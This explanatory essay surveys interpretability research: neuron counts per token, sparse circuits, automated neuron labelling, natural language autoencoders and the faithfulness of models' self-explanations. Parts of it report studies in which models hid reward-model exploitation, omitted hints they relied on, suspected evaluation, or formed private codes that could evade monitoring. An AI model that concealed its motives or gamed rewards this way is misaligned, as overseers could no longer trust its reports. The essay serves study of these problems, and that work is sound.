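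### More neurons to read

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of weak activations in only one model, so we can't tell from their result what happens as networks grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong forum post, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. The test covered 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Four of the model families were dense, meaning their models have no separate experts.

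| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. At one neuron per second, a person would need about four hours to read the neurons behind a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 79 hours in the largest.

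These results fit Cammarata's claim that larger models have narrower neurons. In a larger model, each neuron could be easier to understand while the whole computation takes longer to understand. Olah's curve doesn't rule this out. In all four families, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which rose 100-fold in Gemma 3.

Some of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller allowance, which makes the test stricter for them.

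inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models really are. Tigges and colleagues left out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other models of this type, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. It is not known whether this also applies to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

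### From readable neurons to a readable network

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times gives his example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the meaning of a combination may not follow from the meanings of its parts. GPT-2 XL's neurons form

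$$\frac{307{,}200 \times 307{,}199}{2} \approx 47 \text{ billion}$$

pairs, and there are vastly more groups of three or four. Nobody can inspect them all, so a complete list of what each neuron means would not guarantee that the network contains nothing dangerous.

Counting readable neurons also leaves out the attention steps, so a high percentage does not show how much of the network people understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, puts current understanding of top models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. He and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because naming a neuron is much easier than working out everything it does together with the others.

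Cammarata expects this to get easier as research progresses. He compares it to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each solved part limits what the neighbouring parts can be. For this to work, a neuron's role has to depend mostly on a few other neurons, and researchers have found some evidence that it does.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly, to find the neurons that contribute most to particular behaviours. On a standard test of whether a model matches verbs to their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. Other questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and altering those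 neurons changed the answer. Descriptions of the computation in terms of neurons were about as compact as those from sparse autoencoders, and did not require training a second network.

This is far fewer than the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token. That larger set has to preserve all of the model's predictions, so it includes every neuron that affects the probability of any possible next token. Explaining why a model produced "is" instead of "are" requires only the neurons that raise the probability of one relative to the other. Rudin's credit model similarly filled pages, but one condition was enough to explain a refusal. A network too large for anyone to read in full may still allow short, correct explanations of particular behaviours.

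However, researchers must know about a behaviour before they can look for its circuit, and the behaviours that raise safety concerns are often ones nobody has thought of. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern about Goodfire's results. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text might do something else on gibberish, on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt, or on a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The post proposes testing the methods on such inputs, and suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

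### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also try to make networks readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of their parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had very few connections, so people could follow them one at a time.

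One of their tasks was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then carries this information to the end of the text, and the model outputs the matching mark. To isolate circuits like this, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

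Among models of the same size, those with more weights set to zero had simpler circuits but were less capable. A larger model, however, could be as capable as a smaller one and have simpler circuits, because training could spread the computation over more neurons with fewer connections each. The researchers controlled both the size and the number of connections, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models that complexity and interpretability are not always opposed.

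But Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, while large language models have billions. For now, building a leading language model this way is impractical.

They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate activations between them. A researcher could then study a behaviour in the sparse model, which is easier to read, and check whether a change made there has the same effect when translated to the ordinary model. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is still a separate network that could misrepresent the ordinary one, as sparse autoencoders did.

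## Whether a language model can correctly describe what is inside a network

Even if most neurons have a meaning that people can recognize, somebody has to find it. Describing Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons at five minutes each would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use language models for this work. These models are at least as opaque as the networks they describe, so the value of their descriptions depends on how well people can test them.

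### Labelling neurons with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the method at OpenAI that most later work builds on. GPT-4 was the explainer model and GPT-2 the target:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label for what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
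3. An ordinary program scores the label by how closely the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

Suppose a neuron responds to words about fishing and boats, but GPT-4 labels it "words about fishing". The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| old | 0 | 0 |
| fishing | 10 | 9 |
| boat | 8 | 0 |
| sank | 0 | 0 |

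The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $p_i$ are the actual and predicted activations on token $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages, here 3.6 and 1.8. This gives

$$r = \frac{57.6}{\sqrt{99.2 \times 64.8}} \approx 0.72$$

Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations would score about 0. The label therefore scores fairly well, although it misses one of the two words that activate the neuron. With the label "fishing and boats", GPT-4 might predict 9 and 8 for those words, which would score above 0.99.

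OpenAI released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. In the announcement, which AI Singapore republished in 2024, the company conceded that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels. They also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its first label and revised it based on the neuron's responses to them.

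A good label can also get a low score because GPT-4 makes bad predictions from it. If Cammarata's 2026 re-audit of GPT-2 XL is right, many of the low-scoring neurons did have one main meaning.

### High scores that mislead

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Jing Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels that GPT-4 was most confident about in two ways. The first test treated a label as a claim that the neuron activates on *all and only* the texts that refer to a concept. The label "fishing" fails if the neuron ignores some mentions of fishing or responds to something else. The second test treated the label as a claim that the model uses the neuron to carry the concept through to its output, so that changing the neuron's activation should change what the model does with the concept. Even these labels had high error rates on the first test, and the second test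 found little or no causal effect.

The second result is less damaging than the first. Shone and Dunlap found that knowledge is often spread over many neurons. A neuron can therefore represent fishing without having much effect on its own, but its label doesn't explain why the model wrote about fishing.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, made labelling neurons much cheaper in 2024. Its researchers generated several labels for each neuron from different sets of examples, and trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the labels that scored best. They trained another small model to predict activations from labels. This removes the need for GPT-4, but the Llama model learns to write whatever labels score well, including ones that predict only the strongest activations.

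In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues report a sharper problem with the scores. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random numbers in place of the trained parameters. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the directions. To score each label, they had the Llama model use it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in texts. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

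The labels for the random networks could still be accurate. A random network turns the same word into the same vector each time, so a direction in it can respond to one particular word, and "the word 'table'" is then an accurate label. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance. They also found that directions in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but this did not happen in the random networks. The usual score does not measure this difference, so a high average score cannot show that the labels describe anything the network learned.

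### Translating a whole activation

A label describes one neuron across all texts. Someone investigating a particular answer usually wants to know everything the network represents at one moment, across thousands of neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Anthropic, May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train language models to write this kind of description directly. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), takes the full vector for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model, and passes it through two more language models.

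The *verbalizer* turns the activation into text. It is a copy of the target model, with a prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. Before the first layer, the method replaces the placeholder's own vector with the target's activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about the activation.

The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target's layers up to the one under study. It takes only the verbalizer's passages as input and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

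Let $h$ be the original activation, $z$ the text, and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

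where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. A score of 0.75 means that the remaining error is a quarter of the error from always guessing the average.

A plain copy of the target model outputs nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from one of its own later layers in place of a word. Training therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would most need in order to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce this list from the target's activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to estimate the activation from the list. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

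Training then continues with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more probable. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's style drifts from that of the warm start. For the three Claude models in the paper, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

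The error minimized in training does not measure whether a description is readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The readable style comes from Claude's summaries and the penalty, so a description's fluency is not evidence that it is accurate.

### Rhymes, Russian and a hidden motive

To support their method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its descriptions by other means in a series of cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggests the model plans its rhyme in advance.

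To test this, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor produced one activation from the original text and another from the edited text. They subtracted the first from the second and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). Replacing the whole activation with the one produced from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

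Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make that word more likely whether or not the model had planned anything. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were "penalized". Adding the resulting vector made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the setup was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

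The language-switching case is more convincing because it led to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Across five such conversations, the text repeatedly mentioned the language the model eventually switched to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language, and they found such pairs when they searched the data.

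Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether NLAs help with a complete investigation. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the flaws of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model acted on 47 of the flaws and concealed the reason. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to find out why the model behaved strangely. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

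This is a clear improvement on a hard task, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen with the idea of reward-model flaws. It did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

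It is also somewhat unclear where the winning descriptions came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It could have recognized chocolate in a recipe and supplied the connection from its own parameters, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models. This uncertainty hardly matters to an investigator, because either source would reveal what the model had learned, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it added the chocolate.

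### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that it describes the activation truthfully. Similarly, "the tall doctor by the window" can direct someone at a party to the right person even if she is really a lawyer.

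In one of Anthropic's own examples, the target model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer incorrectly wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty. This error can still help the reconstructor produce a good estimate, because the title indicates that the subject is Korean dynastic history.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much reconstruction depends on such details. He took an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and collected 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions. When he replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. He calls this figure a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Reconstruction still worked when he paraphrased the descriptions but collapsed when he masked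 their content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

Many of the specific facts were probably missing from the activation. Dingeto trained simple linear classifiers to read the activations, and they recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write in specific detail may therefore invent details that the activation doesn't contain.

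Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly, using the reconstructor of one released NLA as the judge. The reconstructor chose the description of the right activation over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

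There were only 35 of these comparisons, and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 47% to 73%. The experiment also counts the verbalizer's original description as the true one, although such descriptions usually contain false claims already. The experiment is good evidence that choosing the right activation is much easier than spotting one false claim, but weak evidence about how well the reconstructor can spot one.

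A verbalizer and reconstructor could even develop a private code, in which false words carry information that only that reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found this in all five of his standard training runs with small artificial examples, where he knew what every activation contained. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the false words mostly stopped helping to reconstruct the activations, while true claims still helped.

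So far, full-size NLAs do not seem to use their descriptions as a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse each time. Denamganaï also found that paraphrasing made very little difference. The false details in these descriptions therefore look like ordinary invention rather than a code.

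### How many of the claims are false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model was given only the NLA's description and tried to answer questions about the original text's topic, grammar and so on, and to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another checked each claim in the description against the original text.

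| Target model | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So the descriptions were useful even though most of their claims had no basis in the text. In one example, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text had just given someone's real name, but misquoted it, first as "Kristopher Ellis" and later as "Tracy Ellzell".

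Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, so it is unclear which result is typical, but neither found that training reduces confabulation. Lek and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Turner in which different warm starts led to similar reconstruction accuracy but descriptions that differed in plausibility. If better and worse descriptions can give equally good reconstructions, the FVE is a poor guide to which description to believe.

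Anthropic's researchers therefore do not take individual claims at face value. They looked for signs that a claim is more likely to be true, and found three:

- Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names, sources or quotations.
- Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

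In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the errors by rewarding accuracy directly. During training, Claude checked the verbalizer's claims against the text and the model's likely continuations. Using these checks for a short period at the end of training made the claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using them throughout mostly made the descriptions vaguer. For a passage about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one checked throughout training wrote "likely university setting", which is true but would fit a great many texts.

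### Information that is not in the text

All of these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading, which people can read for themselves. NLAs are interesting mainly for their claims about what people cannot learn from the text, and the evidence on those claims is mixed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model's guesses were nearly always better when it worked from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but did not report when asked directly. The NLA was not the best way to get these answers, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone.

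Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a positive result from outside Anthropic in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took models trained to keep a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and gave the difference to an NLA. Its text revealed the word for most of the models. The researchers knew each secret, so they could properly test whether the NLA was right.

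A related method uses an *activation oracle*, a language model that receives an activation together with a question about it, such as whether the target model has detected that it is being tested. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because the prompt told the target model what to do. An oracle is convenient for someone who knows what to look for, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question slightly could shift their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a confident but fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

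An NLA gets no question, so there is less to prompt such a guess. It can also raise things nobody would have thought to ask about, such as whether Opus 4.6 took an English speaker for a Russian. Chalnev independently developed *cycle-consistent activation oracles*, which combine the two approaches. The verbalizer first learns by answering questions and predicting nearby words, then trains with a reconstructor much as an NLA does. The second stage rewards the verbalizer for recovering the activation, so the same doubts about false details apply.

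The most serious negative result concerns causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected thousands of cases in which a model did something unexpected, and found out why by editing the prompt. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code:

`randomNum(max, min)`

The model gave the wrong range for this function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

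Karvonen and colleagues then showed a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions of agents using models from any of the three companies tested. The paper shares three authors with the original NLA paper, so hostility to the method or inexperience with it is unlikely to explain the result.

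The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. A description could mention "max" and "min" and also a wrong range, leaving the agent to guess whether they were connected. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used NLAs to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores improved early in training, but neither further training nor better NLAs raised them after that. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

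This limits what even a perfectly accurate description could achieve. The bank's customer in the loan example wants to know why the model acted as it did, which is different from knowing what it represents at one token.

### Where the regress stops

An NLA adds two opaque models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, to the one that people wanted to understand. If the only reason to believe the verbalizer's descriptions were that the reconstructor could use them, people would be relying on one model they can't read to check another. But investigators don't have to understand the verbalizer to find faulty training data. The mismatched prompts and answers were in the data whether or not the description was accurate, and a false lead would have wasted only the time the researchers spent searching.

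The same approach worked when Opus 4.6 ignored the output of a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. The NLA made this hypothesis easier to find, and the researchers confirmed it with a slower method that does not depend on the NLA. They traced which internal features had contributed to the output, and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

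A claim that a model believes something is harder to check. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Adding a vector that represents being tested raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

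Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but point out that this state could represent artificial wording or a typical benchmark format instead of a belief. Their reading also fits the results. The distinction may not matter to a researcher who wants to know which of two tests looks less realistic to the model, but it matters to a regulator who wants to know what the model believes.

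A description that mentions no suspicion is even weaker evidence that suspicion was absent. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each response. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude stated it in its answers.

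## Whether a model's account of itself is true

A natural language autoencoder needs two extra models to put a single activation into words. Asking the target model why it did what it did would be much simpler. Sarkar objects that the reply is only more predicted text, but predicted text can be true, so researchers need to measure how often it is. They have tested three kinds of self-report: reasons given after an answer, a chain of thought written before the answer, and direct reports of an internal state.

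### Reasons given after an answer

An early test used ChatGPT. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, gave it 100 sentences from film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. It also had to score every word from −1 to 1 for its importance to that verdict. They compared its scores with those from two older methods that work by deleting words. One of these, occlusion, gives the word $w$ the score

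$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

where $f(x)$ is ChatGPT's numerical prediction for the sentence $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the sentence without $w$. The other, the surrogate method LIME, deletes random groups of words.

If a word mattered, deleting it should change the prediction. When ChatGPT gave its verdict first and the scores afterwards, deleting the words it had ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.27 on average, the same as for LIME and better than the 0.20 for occlusion. ChatGPT's scores also took much less computation, since LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences for each explanation.

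However, the methods often disagreed about which words mattered, so the methods' similar results may only mean that the test doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues raise this possibility. ChatGPT's verdicts hardly depended on single words, and deleting the word it had ranked highest reversed the verdict only 7% of the time.

One review in their paper calls it "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. This time ChatGPT scored the words before giving its verdict, with 0.8 for "good", 0.6 for "sign", −0.5 for "never" and −0.7 for "coma". All its scores for the sentence add up to +2.3, but it then correctly called the review negative. It evidently didn't reach the verdict by adding up the scores, and the scores don't show how it did.

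Newer tests measure whether explanations help to predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict another model's behaviour with and without its self-explanations. The explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best ones corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. Poché and colleagues found that a language model can predict another model's mistakes by making the same ones, but that alone cannot explain these gains, because the same predictors were less accurate without the explanations.

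Even a correct explanation does not show that the model used information about its own internal states. If a model refuses a loan to someone with high debts, anyone who read the application could guess that the debts were the reason, and would often be right, because banks often refuse such people. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore counts a process as introspection only if it reveals the model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could run with no more computation. This matters in practice because a sensible guess will be wrong when the model has refused someone for a strange reason, such as a surname beginning with Z.

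Comparison with a simple classifier has already undermined one impressive result, in which language models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that the classifier did at least as well using only the words of the input. When they made labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always giving the most common label.

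Binder and colleagues found better evidence of self-knowledge. A model in their study predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model trained on records of that behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that this requires access an outsider lacks, but note that the model was specially trained for the task and may have simulated its own computation. A model can predict its answer by working it out again without being able to explain why it would give that answer.

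### Planting a hint

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike reasons given afterward. But it can still omit a factor that changed the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this by adding a cue to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models often followed the cue without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering.

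Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts both studies and ran the test on 12 open models:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with (B).
2. It receives the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, say (C). One hint claims that a Stanford professor believes the answer is (C).
3. If the model now answers (C), the test counts the hint as having influenced it.
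4. A judge, usually another language model, checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is

$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

This design's strength is that the experimenter planted the likely cause of the change, so nobody has to look inside the model to find it.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models did not omit it for lack of space. Further training on correct outcomes raised the rates modestly, then stopped helping. Models trained to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

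Young found much higher rates. His models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it influenced, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. He suggests more explicit hints, a more lenient judge, and changes to the hosted model since 2025 as possible reasons for the difference. A rate from one study is therefore not a fixed property of a model.

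Even within his study, the results depend on the counting method. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4's judgements with those of a procedure that first searches for telltale words, then sends only the unclear cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
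| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search and Claude's judgments differ most on the professor hint. The word search counts any mention of what the professor believes, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. A model might mention the professor, argue for (C) on other grounds, and present the professor's agreement as a coincidence. It would then have mentioned the real cause but denied its importance, so whether its reasoning counts as faithful depends on the definition.

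Some of the unacknowledged cases may also be accurate accounts, because the hint may not have influenced the answer. Young ran each question only once with each hint, and a model that switches from the right answer to a random wrong one will pick the hinted option a third of the time.

People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who read the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes the difference as a sign that models suppress what they recognized. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked what had influenced them. Either way, a bank that prints only the final answer in its letters may be leaving out the more informative part.

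Models acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Such reasoning might help an auditor who is looking for cheating, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how the model solved the puzzle. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that chains of thought can help people monitor a model for misbehaviour even if they don't fully describe its computation.

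The correctness of an answer is not a reliable sign of faithful reasoning either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) sorted 1,183 chains of thought by whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was faithful. The reasoning was faithful in 77% of the chains with correct answers and 48% of those with wrong answers. Models often showed how they had gone wrong on logic problems, but more often invented a plausible justification on questions of fact.

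The hint test also requires reasoning that people can read. If training rewards only the final answer, a model may stop reasoning in ordinary language or stop writing its reasoning out. People would then have less to check, even if the model's answers improved.

### Injecting a concept

With a direct report of an internal state, such as "I am thinking about bread", researchers need some way to know what the state really was. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, solved this by creating the state himself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method *concept injection*. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected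 one, and changed its activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the vector for "bread", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

The model succeeded if it gave a coherent reply that reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise write an odd word, read it back, and infer that something had happened. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 started to deny any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" partway through, and only then reversed its answer.

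At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. A general tendency to agree therefore doesn't explain the successful reports, which depended on what was happening inside the network.

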